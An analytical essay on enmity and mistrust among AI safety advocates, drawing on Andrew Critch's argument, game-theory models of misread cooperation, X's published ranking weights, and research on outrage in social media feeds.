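Muehlhauser's colleague and the reader who queried the two journalists settled the matter quickly because neither suspected the other of lying. People in these disputes often do, and then even a correction can look like a trick. In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, published on LessWrong on 9 March 2026, Andrew Critch tried to explain how this suspicion develops. Critch runs a company called Encultured AI, works about a day a week at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and was once a research fellow at MIRI. He had been worried about the problem for some time, and a list of priorities for the field that he published in May 2023 included "less vilification of OpenAI".

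### From enmity to catastrophe

According to Critch, promoting enmity makes conflict more likely, and conflict makes catastrophe more likely. He uses "promoting enmity" to mean drawing attention to hostility between parties in a way that makes the hostility more likely. For example, somebody might announce that the leaders of two groups with a tense and dangerous relationship obviously hate each other and want to destroy each other. If the leaders believe this, they are a little more likely to become or stay enemies. The speaker may be sincere, may even be right, and may bear neither group ill will. Critch calls this a kind of hyperstition, an idea that helps to make itself true when people believe it.

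Critch uses "bad vibe" to mean a raised estimate of the chance that other parties are acting in bad faith, and so aren't open to peaceful coexistence or to any deal that benefits both sides. In the extreme case, Alice is convinced that Bob wants the exact opposite of everything she wants, so she sees no reason to look for an outcome they would both prefer.

He illustrates the idea with a scale, in which Alice talks about two groups called X and Y.

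| Degree of promoting enmity | Where Alice speaks | What she says |
|---|---|---|
| None | In private, when a member of a third group asks whether the leaders of X and Y hate each other | She isn't sure, or would rather the leaders answered that |
| Minimal | Once, to a colleague with no connection to X or Y | She thinks the leaders basically hate each other |
| Weak | To a few colleagues who have connections to X and Y | The same |
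| Moderate | In a group meeting that involves X and Y | Obviously X and Y want to destroy each other if they can |
| Strong | In a high-profile social media post | She warns X's leader that Y's leader hates them and wants to destroy them |

Alice says the same thing at the minimal and weak levels, but to different listeners. At higher levels, she also sounds more certain. Neither the truth nor the novelty of her statement affects its place on the scale. Critch would rate her public post as strong even if everyone already believed it, because she had milder options. The scale is therefore more useful for choosing how to make a statement than for judging how much harm a particular post did.

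Critch believes that people who talk this way are increasing the risk of extinction, but he says he is arguing only that the harmful pathway exists. He accepts that open discussion also does good, which may outweigh the harm. He guesses that perhaps hundreds of people promote enmity around AI to some degree, and he thinks activists are especially prone to it because dramatic stories about enemies attract attention. His evidence is thin, partly because many of his observations come from private or semi-private conversations that he thought it would be impolite to repeat.

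He spends little time on the second link. He writes that groups are more likely to destroy each other if they strongly expect to have to do so to get what they want. That is hard to deny, but it leaves open how often hostile words between advocates, companies and officials lead that far. A less dramatic version is easier to believe. Governments and companies are unlikely to agree to a pause if each expects the others to cheat, which should worry anyone who wants one.

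Critch's one public example comes from a dispute between the American government and Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Hegseth announced on X on 27 February 2026, after months of negotiations, that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. Yudkowsky then claimed, in an X post addressed to Hegseth, that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch doubts that they would. He also found it odd that none of the top-ranked replies asked whether promoting enmity between military leaders and AI developers was helpful.

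Hegseth and Anthropic knew they were in a fight without Yudkowsky telling them. A commenter under *Department of War*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the same events, pointed out that Hegseth had singled out the effective altruism movement too. But Yudkowsky's claim also covered the leaders of other companies, and one of those companies, OpenAI, was on good terms with the department. Haggstrom noted in *The U.S. Department of War's war on Anthropic* that OpenAI had agreed to replace Anthropic as the department's main AI supplier.

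### When it stops being worth approaching a rival

A made-up example shows how a change of belief can end a relationship. Suppose an advocate is deciding whether to propose a joint statement to a rival organisation. The advocate gains 4 points if the rival acts in good faith, and loses 1 if it leaks the draft to embarrass them. If p is the probability of good faith, the average gain is 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 20%. If the advocate's estimate of p falls below that, they would expect to lose by making the approach and may stop contacting the rival.

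If the advocate puts the chance that the rival is acting in good faith at 30%, the average gain is 0.5, so the advocate approaches the rival. If somebody then publicly accuses the rival of dishonesty and the advocate's estimate falls to 15%, the average gain becomes −0.25 and the advocate gives up, although the rival has done nothing new. By Bayes' rule, the accusation only has to be about 2.4 times as likely when the rival is acting in bad faith as when it is acting in good faith to have this effect. An accusation from someone who would have made it either way provides no evidence, but a listener who doesn't know the accuser can't tell whether that is the case.

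The new belief is also hard to correct. A few failed approaches would have shown the advocate if 30% was too trusting, but at 15% the advocate makes no approaches and so never finds out if that estimate is too suspicious. Meanwhile the rival may notice the silence and lower its own estimate of the advocate. It then has less reason to behave well if anyone does get in touch, so an accusation that was false at first can become true.

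People can come to expect bad faith even without an accuser. According to *Escalation and perception*, a LessWrong essay on conflict in general, people in a brewing conflict respond to small changes in the other side's behaviour. They act on what they think they see, and they can usually find something to worry about.

How much an accusation matters depends on the stakes. An approach is worthwhile when p, the probability of good faith, is greater than L/(G + L), where G is the gain from good faith and L is the loss from bad faith. If the gain were 20 and the loss 1, the threshold would be about 5%, and the same accusation would not change the decision. If the gain were 4 and the loss 16, the threshold would be 80%, and the advocate would never have made the approach. So two people can agree about how honest Anthropic is and still disagree about whether to deal with it, for example if one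 thinks misplaced trust leads to embarrassment and the other thinks it leads to extinction.

### Copying an opponent who is easy to misread

People in these disputes often use the language of game theory to talk about trust, as Alexander did when he complained of cooperating while others defected. In an earlier quarrel between people who worry about extinction from AI and critics who don't, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum said that if the other player is "constantly defecting", it is probably time to start defecting back. The writer thought the critics had become more vitriolic, but admitted in a footnote that this impression might come from watching for vitriol more closely.

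The terms "cooperate" and "defect" come from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose one or the other without knowing what the other player will do. With the standard payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. Players who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other, and *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wedekind and Milinski, 1996) describes this repeated game as the standard model of how cooperation evolves among egoists. Its best-known strategy, tit for tat, is to cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move.

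Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move will cooperate forever, as long as neither makes a mistake. But suppose Ann mistakes Ben's cooperation for a defection. She defects in the next round while Ben cooperates. Then Ben copies her defection and Ann copies his cooperation. They keep taking turns defecting until one of them misreads another move, which is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation.

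The long-run result is easy to work out. Call the chance of misreading a move e, and let x be the share of rounds in which each player cooperates. A player cooperates after reading cooperation correctly, which happens in (1 − e)x of rounds, or after mistaking a defection for cooperation, which happens in e(1 − x) of them. So

x = (1 − e)x + e(1 − x)

and the only solution is x = 1/2, whatever the error rate. If mistakes are rare, the decline just takes longer. When players misread 5% of moves, the chance that each cooperates is about 74% after seven rounds and 56% after twenty. Eventually all four combinations of moves are equally common, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 per round instead of 3.

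Players can largely repair this by letting some apparent defections pass. Suppose each of them responds to an apparent defection by cooperating anyway a third of the time. If s is the share of rounds in which a player sees cooperation, correctly or not, then x = s + (1 − s)/3. Putting in s = (1 − e)x + e(1 − x) and solving gives

x = (1 + 2e)/(1 + 4e)

With 5% of moves misread, the players now cooperate about 92% of the time and average 2.91 per round.

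A third is also about the highest rate of forgiveness that still deters cheating. Someone who cheats once against a forgiving opponent gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the opponent retaliates in the next round, the cheater gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. If the opponent forgives with probability f, the expected loss is 3(1 − f), which is at least 2 only when f is a third or less. Above that, occasional cheating raises a player's score, assuming that the players care about the next round as much as this one.

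Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached a similar strategy by simulation in 1992. They began with 99 random strategies, each defined by how likely a player was to cooperate after an opponent's cooperation and after an opponent's defection. According to Frozen Evolution, a website on evolutionary biology, their strategy was "generous tit for tat", which forgives 30% of defections and does better than plain tit for tat when players make mistakes. Discover's *Forgiveness Math* reports that the forgiving players needed help from less forgiving ones, who later disappeared.

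### Where public argument differs from the game

The derivation above assumes that Ann is as likely to mistake an attack for a friendly act as the reverse, but on X hardly anyone mistakes an insult for a compliment. If players misread only friendly moves, two players who copy each other eventually stop cooperating and never start again. Forgiving players do nearly as well as before. The table gives the long-run share of rounds in which each player cooperates when both misread 5% of the moves they can misread.

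| Strategy of both players | They misread moves of both kinds | They misread only friendly moves |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last move | 50% | 0% |
| Copy the last move, but forgive a third of apparent defections | 92% | 91% |

Unlike the players in the game, advocates don't agree about what counts as defecting. Bensinger thinks experts owe the public their frank opinions, so he can regard a blunt criticism of another organisation as a contribution to the common good. Alexander regarded some criticism of this kind as sabotage. When people disagree like this, misreading happens nearly every time somebody criticises. If players misread a third of friendly moves, even forgiving ones cooperate only 60% of the time. Advocates would do better to agree about what counts as an attack than to forgive more.

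A group is also made up of many players. Suppose an organisation has twenty people who post online, and each independently has a 5% chance of posting something hostile in a given week. In about 64% of weeks, at least one of them will. A rival who treats any hostile post as the organisation's own move will conclude that it defects most of the time, though each member is civil in nineteen weeks out of twenty. Alexander made a milder version of this mistake when he took several people's attacks for MIRI's strategy. Bystanders may each misread a different post, so they can come away with different accounts of who started the dispute.

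Ann and Ben move at the same time, but people online take turns, which Wedekind and Milinski treat as a separate version of the game. When two copiers take turns, each player copies the move just before, so after a single misreading both defect until one of them misreads a move again. In the long term, they still cooperate only half the time.

But advocates, unlike Ann and Ben, can ask what the other person meant. In his later book on repeated games, Sigmund discusses a strategy called contrite tit for tat, in which a player who has defected by mistake accepts the punishment without hitting back. Contrition works only if people know that the mistake was theirs. Ann doesn't, because she thinks Ben started it. Alexander learned of his mistake from Yudkowsky and apologised.

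### Enmity that exists on one side already

The first objection in the thread under Critch's post was that enmity isn't always mutual. If A treats B as an enemy and B doesn't realise it, B may be worse off than if B had been more hostile. The objector thought many of the people Critch would accuse of promoting enmity believe they are on B's side and are warning B about A. The objector agreed that mutual enmity almost always does great harm but said this doesn't follow for one-way enmity. Enemies can also limit their hostility, for instance by agreeing not to use chemical weapons, or stay open to later reconciliation.

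The threshold model supports this objection as much as it supports Critch. Suppose the real chance of good faith is 10% but B believes it is 30%. B keeps making approaches and loses 0.5 on average each time. Correcting B's belief prevents that loss. Whether an accusation helps or harms therefore depends largely on its accuracy, which Critch's scale leaves out. The scale does account for whether Alice warns B privately, in which case A doesn't hear that B has become an enemy.

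Alfour makes a similar case from the field's history. Many people once recommended jobs on OpenAI's safety teams. He thinks anyone who had regarded OpenAI as an enemy would have foreseen that a company racing to build very capable AI would use all its research for that purpose, including the research it called safety. The forecast is reasonable, but people could have based it on the company's incentives, without assuming that no arrangement with OpenAI could ever benefit both sides.

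Someone else in the thread argued that even mutual enmity can help. If group A is harming group B but sincerely believes it is doing good, and B will act only if it is angry, then B gains from the anger. This commenter added that provoking it doesn't require lies or even accusations of malice, since people can get just as angry about negligence. The first objector replied that enmity would still make it harder to show A its mistake, that B would waste effort on hostile acts that achieved nothing, and that A might fight back and win. Another commenter thought the harm was partly the purpose, because a party that suffers from the hostility has a reason to negotiate.

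Critch agreed that warning people about their enemies can help them, but denied that Yudkowsky was doing this. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had attacked both Amodei and Hegseth in several posts, and had called Hegseth's position the worse of the two. Critch thought that attacking Hegseth while "helping" him with a warning stirred up both camps. The objector then reread the post and decided that Yudkowsky was addressing the world's political leaders, with Hegseth as a stand-in. The objector admitted that the wording was confusing, but quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky says that "you, politicians, crushed his competitor", meaning Sam Altman's competitor, Anthropic. On this reading, Yudkowsky was warning politicians about the heads of AI companies.

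The passages the objector quotes support this reading, since "politicians" can't refer to Hegseth alone. Another of Yudkowsky's posts, which Haggstrom quotes, makes it less likely that he wanted to set the camps against each other for its own sake. He tells the department that he is on neither side and is "against whoever is currently behaving like more of a disaster". He says this is usually the AI companies, but that he is temporarily on Anthropic's side in this conflict. The post about toilet paper would still stay at the top of Critch's scale, because it is a public message to one powerful group that another would get rid of it. It is also very hard to check, because it is a prediction about what the heads of several companies would do with a power they don't have.

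Others in the thread worried about what officials would do if they believed the warning. One expected them to restrict the developers' safety measures in the name of national sovereignty. Another thought Yudkowsky was roughly correct but feared that members of the administration would want the power for themselves, confident that it wouldn't destroy them as it would everyone else.

### True accounts of hostility

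Another commenter objected that Critch's advice to avoid promoting enmity would make people less honest, and used Altman and Amodei as the example. In this commenter's opinion, anyone who has followed the two men closely knows that their relationship has very likely gone beyond ordinary competition. The commenter would have to consider the advice before mentioning this in a meeting or online, and might end up saying something different. Policymakers attend international AI summits assuming that the heads of the companies can work together at least as well as other business leaders, and people write plans for governing AI that depend on it. If the assumption is false, people who keep quiet about it are helping others to make a mistake.

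Critch's general remark that speakers can sometimes get the good without the bad is not a good enough answer to this objection. Officials whose plans depend on two companies cooperating need to know whether they will, but an account of what each leader has refused to do is much more useful to them than the claim that one leader hates another. Similarly, a reader of a different LessWrong post, which accused Anthropic of being untrustworthy, asked for fewer, well-supported claims, with the inferences kept separate. Otherwise, the reader thought, such criticism mostly creates "a miasma of distrust" without establishing which clear standard the company has broken. A documented broken promise leads people to expect bad faith on promises of that kind, while a general impression of dishonesty leads them to expect it in every possible deal, including ones that would have worked.

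### Opponents who may be doing something lethal

The longest argument in the thread began with the commenter who refused to compromise with people building something likely to destroy humanity. One participant replied that being on the other side of a conflict is different from valuing murder for its own sake. Someone who values murder would keep trying to kill even after getting what they asked for, the participant argued, and most AI researchers aren't like that. The same participant advised critics to condemn what researchers do without telling them what kind of people they are, because people who are told they are murderers may feel free to do other terrible things.

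The commenter answered that very few people are trying to build superintelligence, and that if harsh words made one of them quit, this would be a win even if that person then felt free to do other bad things. The participant was more worried about researchers who wouldn't quit. These researchers might come to see themselves as deliberately evil, and people who would otherwise have talked to them might decide they couldn't be persuaded. In the threshold model, the accusation would then lower everyone else's estimate as well as the accuser's.

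Another participant compared the commenter's certainty with that of people who believe vaccines or genetically modified food will kill them, and who could justify hating scientists on the same grounds. The commenter called this a false equivalence, because accomplished scientists don't claim that vaccines have a substantial chance of killing everyone. That is a good answer about the evidence, but it doesn't justify hating the researchers, many of whom don't accept that evidence. A researcher who is honestly mistaken about the danger may be doing something lethal and still be open to an argument or a treaty.

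Another person pointed out that countries at war sometimes make treaties, and that politicians argue peacefully about policies that will certainly cost lives. This person would support laws imprisoning people who build such systems for profit, but read the commenter as vaguely threatening violence and considered that a very dangerous line to cross. The commenter replied that threatening anyone would not be prudent at this time, but that people should be able to discuss it. They added that willingness to fight includes nonviolent resistance, and that nearly everyone on LessWrong avoids conflict too much.

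In another reply, someone pointed out a gap in the commenter's argument. Even if someone is trying to kill you and you have every right to stop them, force may not be the best way. This person wrote that one should compromise if that would stop them peacefully, and use force if that would work better. Whether a compromise would work depends on what the developers would accept, and someone who has already decided that the developers are enemies is unlikely to ask them.

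## What social media adds

Whether advocates think a rival is acting in good faith depends on which of the rival's posts they see, and on X a ranking program chooses most of them. The default For You feed mixes posts from accounts the reader follows with posts from strangers, and ranks first those the reader seems most likely to react to. It can therefore rank a harsh post about another organisation highly even if nobody at X intends to promote conflict.

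### How X scores a hostile post

According to the documentation that X (2026) released in May, the system gathers recent posts from the accounts a reader follows and adds posts from strangers that resemble what the reader has engaged with before. A model derived from Grok, the AI system of Elon Musk's company xAI, then estimates how likely this reader is to like, reply to, repost or quote each post. It also estimates how likely the reader is to report the post, or to mute or block its author. Each probability P has a weight w, and the post's score is the weighted sum:

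score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

In August 2026, X published the weights its algorithm uses to rank posts. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 5 for a reply or quote post, against −59 for a mute, −31 for a block and −234 for a report. Replies used to count for even more relative to reposts. In the code Twitter released in 2023, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by NYU's CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics.

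One report does not cancel 468 likes, though some users concluded that it does by dividing the weight on reports (234) by the weight on likes (0.5). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer went through the code with the help of AI, explains that the formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that one reader will like or report the post, not by the number of likes or reports the post already has. Reports are so rare that they need a very large weight to affect the score.

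Suppose a reader follows two people. One posts a mild comment on a rival organisation's policy, and the other accuses the organisation of lying. The probabilities in this table are invented, but the weights are X's.

| Predicted action | Weight | Mild post | Accusing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 4% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Quote | 5 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Mute the author | −59 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
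| **Score** | | **0.064** | **0.131** |

The accusing post scores twice as high, although the reader is less likely to like it, because an angry reply adds as much to the score as a grateful one.

Muting could reverse the order. The penalty would cancel the lead if the reader's chance of muting the accuser rose from 0.05% to about 0.16%, but people may hesitate to mute somebody they work with. Viewing time also adds 0.004 a second by the blog's reading, so a mild post that held the reader about 17 seconds longer would score as high. The blog warns against treating such calculations as real exchange rates, because the result depends on how the model scales its predictions.

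### Friends, strangers and the July change

Hutchinson (2026) reported on 13 July, in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, that X had begun to favour posts from people who follow each other. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the code raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for an original post by a mutual follower. The code also multiplies the whole score of posts from strangers by 0.75.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, defended the change in August. In a post that appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he wrote that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get attention), and that predicting replies was the largest cause. He called the boost for friends' posts "15x", but the published code adds 15 points to the reply weight, making it four times as large.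 Here are the scores for the same two posts, depending on who wrote them.

| Author | Mild post | Accusing post |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 0.048 | 0.098 |
| Someone the reader follows | 0.064 | 0.131 |
| A mutual follower | 0.139 | 0.431 |

For most users the change plausibly works as Bier says. A friend's mild post used to rank below a stranger's accusation and now ranks above it. But many AI safety advocates quarrel with people they have worked with, who probably follow them back. In their feeds, a colleague's accusation used to score twice as high as the same colleague's mild post and now scores three times as high. A measure against strangers' ragebait may therefore make a small community's own quarrels more prominent. This conclusion rests on the weights and the invented probabilities, and would need testing on real feeds.

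### How a post loses its context

The ranking also gives people a reason to take remarks out of their original conversation, as Bensinger did with his answer. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that replies and reposts from followed accounts get the same 0.75 multiplier as strangers' posts, while original posts from followed accounts keep their full score. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, another reading of the code made with AI help, For You showed strangers only original posts by late 2026. A writer who leaves a criticism inside a thread, where readers can see the question that prompted it, reaches fewer people.

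On X, clarifications do worse than the posts they clarify. When several posts by one author are candidates for the same feed, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%. If the accusation is the most provocative, it comes first and the caveats rank lower. X's documentation also describes a filter that removes multiple branches of the same conversation, so a reader may see the accusation without the rebuttal, or the reverse. The model scores each post without considering the others, so a rebuttal does not lower the accusation's score.

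Quote posts spread an accusation to the other side of the dispute. The person quoting adds a comment above the post, so their followers, who mostly share their views, read that the post is outrageous before they read the post itself. Under the August weights, a predicted quote counts five times as much as a predicted repost.

Unlike a quote post, a screenshot has no link to the thread, and it stays the same if the author corrects or deletes the post. X removes posts by accounts a reader has blocked or muted from that reader's feed, but a screenshot of such a post can still appear because another account shared it. Mick found a filter in X's code that would show only one copy of an image in a feed, but X had not switched it on.

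A reply can appear in the feeds of the replier's followers, though at the reduced score, so people who defend an organisation can also spread the attack on it. Replying also changes the replier's own feed, because the ranking model uses past engagement to predict future engagement. Someone who spent last week arguing about Anthropic is likely to see more posts they will want to argue about.

### How far to trust the published code

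X has added some safeguards. Mick reports that once X labels a post as insulting someone, it never reaches the For You feeds of people who don't follow the author. He also reports that X has created labels for posts that fish for replies, which would stop predicted replies from adding to a post's score. He couldn't confirm that this measure was active, because one switch isn't in the public code. Neither kind of label would obviously catch a calm, well-written claim that another organisation is corrupt.

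The published code is also incomplete. According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that bad actors could exploit them. Outside specialists in recommendation systems reviewed the code before its release. Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* still doubted that X runs the code it published, and nobody outside the company can easily check. *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, questioned whether partial publication makes the ranking any clearer, since Grok's role in the ranking was uncertain.

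X also keeps changing the weights. By Mick's count, the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708 by late 2026. In October Musk announced new models to predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read it to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presented this as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. The change could help long, careful explanations, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out that a heated argument can hold attention just as well.

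### What researchers have measured

The best-known result on what spreads on social media is disputed. In 2017 William Brady and colleagues analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each extra word expressing both a moral judgement and an emotion went with about 20% more retweets. The tweets spread mostly among people of the same political leaning.

Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn re-examined this in 2021 by testing how well the number of moral-emotional words in a tweet predicted sharing in data not used to fit the model. They compared it with a deliberately absurd predictor, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appear in the tweet, which did no worse. They concluded that with so much noisy data, a correlation can look impressive and mean very little. Brady and a colleague later pooled the available studies and still found a positive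 association, though a smaller one. The effect may be real, but these results don't justify expecting a post to spread 20% further because it contains one more moral-emotional word.

In a 2021 study, Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden analysed about 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news organisations and members of Congress. Each extra word referring to the opposing party or its politicians was associated with 67% higher odds that someone would share the post, a much stronger association than they found for moral-emotional words. This is also a correlation, and posts that mention opponents may differ in other ways. The finding is closer to the AI safety disputes, though, because it concerns hostile talk about a named group.

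Brady, Molly Crockett and colleagues tested whether likes and shares teach people to express more moral outrage. They used software trained to recognise outrage to analyse 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. When a user's outraged tweets drew twice as many likes and shares as usual, that user expressed about 2–3% more outrage the next day. The effect is small but could add up. It was weaker among users in more extreme networks, perhaps because they were already expressing plenty of outrage. In two experiments with 240 participants in total, people using a simulated Twitter learned to choose outraged posts when those posts got more likes.

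Readers make matters worse by overestimating the anger. In a 2023 study, Brady and colleagues asked people soon after they had tweeted about politics how outraged they had felt, then had other people judge the writers' outrage from the tweets. The readers saw more outrage than the writers reported, and people who used social media heavily to learn about politics overestimated it most. In follow-up experiments, readers who overestimated individuals' outrage also came to see the whole group as more hostile. This corresponds to the case in the game described earlier where players misread only friendly moves.

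### Experiments on the feed itself

Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023. They showed about 800 users tweets the algorithm had picked for them and the newest tweets from accounts they followed, without saying which were which. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest tweets, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the algorithm's political picks made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those picks to the newest political tweets. The newest tweets were often hostile too, so the algorithm strengthened a tendency already present in the accounts users followed.

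Ziv Epstein of Stanford and his colleagues found a similar mismatch using a different method. They collected the feeds of 715 American users for two months and compared the values expressed in the posts with the values the users said they held. Assodigitale's *X amplifica i post che suscitano rabbia* (2026) reports that posts from followed accounts tended to fit the users' values, while the posts the algorithm selected correlated negatively with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to influence the algorithm more than likes did. The study doesn't establish cause, and the researchers recruited its participants in autumn 2024, long before the change Bier describes. Bier's claim that ragebait has since fallen by an order of magnitude rests on X's own figures.

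A study in Nature of nearly 5,000 users of X gives a more mixed picture. According to Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), turning on the For You feed may shift people towards more conservative opinions, and the shift lasted after they returned to a chronological feed. Users had followed new accounts while the algorithm was on and kept following them afterwards. But the researchers found no significant change in how warmly people felt towards the opposing party.

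Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found that changing how much hostility people saw on X changed how they felt about the other party. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), published in Science the following year, they wrote a browser extension that reordered each participant's feed. For ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign, 1,256 people saw either more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. Seeing fewer made participants feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder. The researchers compared the difference to roughly three years of change in American attitudes. This is the strongest evidence here that what a feed shows people affects how they feel about a group, but a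 two-point change will rarely decide whether one person trusts another.

A larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. According to its subtitle, they reduced polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 5,294 still had it in January 2025, so the results may reflect patient users more than typical ones. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, that let people control which values their feeds should favour. The resulting feeds differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. Both projects suggest that platforms could choose to order posts differently.

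### From party politics to a small profession

Nearly all of this research concerns American party politics, so applying it to AI safety advocates is an inference. None of the researchers measured whether two organisations with a shared goal stopped working together after an online quarrel.

Some of the findings should carry over to disputes about AI safety because their causes don't depend on the topic. X runs one ranking system for everybody, so a post about responsible scaling policies ranks higher when the system predicts replies, just as a post about immigration does. Readers of a short text can't hear the writer's tone of voice, whatever the subject. Researchers probably enjoy likes from their own side as much as party activists do.

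The finding about out-group words is harder to apply to AI safety. "Democrat" and "Republican" name two large groups with clear boundaries, while "Open-Phil-ish people" can puzzle even readers who know the organisation well. The effect might be weaker in a field whose members disagree about who is on which side. Or writers might attack loosely defined groups more freely, since hardly anybody can object on the group's behalf.

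The largest difference is that these people know one another. Party activists seldom meet the strangers they insult, whereas Shlegeris could ask Bensinger privately how he had read a sentence, and Alexander could learn from Yudkowsky what MIRI's policy was. Someone who may later need a grant or a job from the other side also has a reason to stay polite. This probably makes public hostility rarer and corrections easier than in party politics. But closeness can also make hostility hurt more, because the target knows the accuser and expected better, and someone who depends on the other side may keep quiet in public while their resentment grows. The political studies can't show which effect is larger.

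### What analyses of AI discussion have found

Some exploratory work has looked at AI discussion itself. A participant in a fellowship on AI and human reasoning, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, mapped who talks about AI on X. The writer started with about 50 hand-picked accounts, used their follow lists to find others, and ranked them by a method like the one Google first used for web pages, in which a link from an important account counts for more. The writer put organisations on a separate list and excluded anyone with more than 300,000 followers. An AI model checked up to 1,000 posts per account for relevance. The writer collected about 400,000 posts from roughly 740 top accounts, had AI summarise each person's views, and grouped the summaries into five clusters.

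Two of the five groups cover the people in these disputes. Members of the first, which the writer called "The Pragmatic Safety Establishment", expect advanced AI soon and think institutions and engineering can manage the danger. Members of the second, "The High P(doom)ers", believe that superintelligence kills everyone by default and that an international moratorium is the only responsible course. The other three groups are people who want to build AI as fast as possible, supporters of open-source models, and sceptics who think current methods won't lead to human-level AI.

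The software separated the two safety camps although no one had set it up to look for a feud. But the clusters depend on AI-written summaries of stated opinions, and someone who partly agrees with both camps has to be placed in one of them. The starting list reflects one person's idea of high-quality discussion, and the follower limit removes some of the loudest voices. Sorting people by opinion also doesn't show how the camps treat each other. To measure acrimony, someone would have to count how often members of one cluster reply to or quote the other, and judge how hostile those posts are.

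The same writer used AI to compare a hand-picked set of essays about where AI is heading. The essays differed on the speed of progress, the main existential risk, the economic effects, geopolitics and how hard alignment is, but they shared some recommendations, including more technical safety research, better security, and national and international regulation. Long essays may leave more room for agreement than posts on X do, but a model asked to find both agreements and disagreements will usually find some of each.

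A second contributor looked beyond the field, using Bluesky to stand in for the American left and Truth Social for the right. They started with about 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social, and had GPT-5 extract claims from 10,000 posts on each site. In the topics both sites discussed, GPT-5 listed 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement, though it sometimes missed jokes and sarcasm. Bluesky was far more negative about AI. The text gave the share of "very negative" claims as 64% there and 15% on Truth Social, but a reader noticed that the chart seemed not to match. The contributor replied that the work was fairly low-effort and shouldn't support firm conclusions, but was confident that a better analysis would also find very little enthusiasm for AI on Bluesky. They thought polarisation over AI was still mild compared with other political issues.

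### What LessWrong rewards instead

LessWrong and X give their users different incentives. Each LessWrong comment has two separate votes, one for whether it is worth reading and one for whether the voter agrees with it. Only the first affects the comment's position and the writer's karma, the site's running score of a user's reputation. A reader can therefore support a well-argued comment that they think is wrong, or vote down a sneer that they agree with. X has no public button for disagreement, so people who object to a post have to reply to it or quote it, and both raise the post's ranking score.

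A comment on LessWrong stays underneath the one it answers, and everyone who opens the page sees the same discussion. Writers have space to quote the sentence they object to. Shlegeris discussed each of Bensinger's three views separately for two groups of people, which would have been hard to do in a short post.

None of this keeps people civil. Shlegeris wrote on LessWrong that Bensinger should be ashamed. The Effective Altruism Forum runs on the same software, and Alex complained in 2023 that a remark about wording had received more votes there than any comment on the substance. On LessWrong, users with more karma cast stronger votes, so established members have more say over which criticisms rise. Long replies also favour people who have hours to spend, and very few officials or journalists will read ten thousand words of comments to find out who was right. Bensinger and Alexander made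 their retractions after the argument moved to LessWrong, but also after a critic whom both took seriously had objected in detail, and one case can't show how much each contributed.

Some LessWrong members think X harms its users even when they aren't fighting. One wrote that it draws users into a fast loop of seeking approval and makes their thinking resemble tweets: "short, vague, lacking in context, status-driven, reactive, and conflict-theoretic". The last term means treating disagreements as fights between interests when they may be honest mistakes. Another member, who had blocked the site for more than half of the previous two years, said that people they respect often spend their time there arguing against positions they don't find interesting.

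Others thought the danger was manageable. One suggested writing long posts and staying reasonable when opponents are nasty, since bystanders notice. Another proposed thinking and writing elsewhere and using X only to distribute the result. The first commenter agreed that this would be less harmful because it avoids the rapid back-and-forth. That fits the study in which people learned from likes to express outrage, although a rise of 2–3% from one day to the next is much milder than the damage the commenter describes. Bensinger said he used sharper words because milder ones had failed, and didn't mention likes.

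## How a feud over tone split PauseAI

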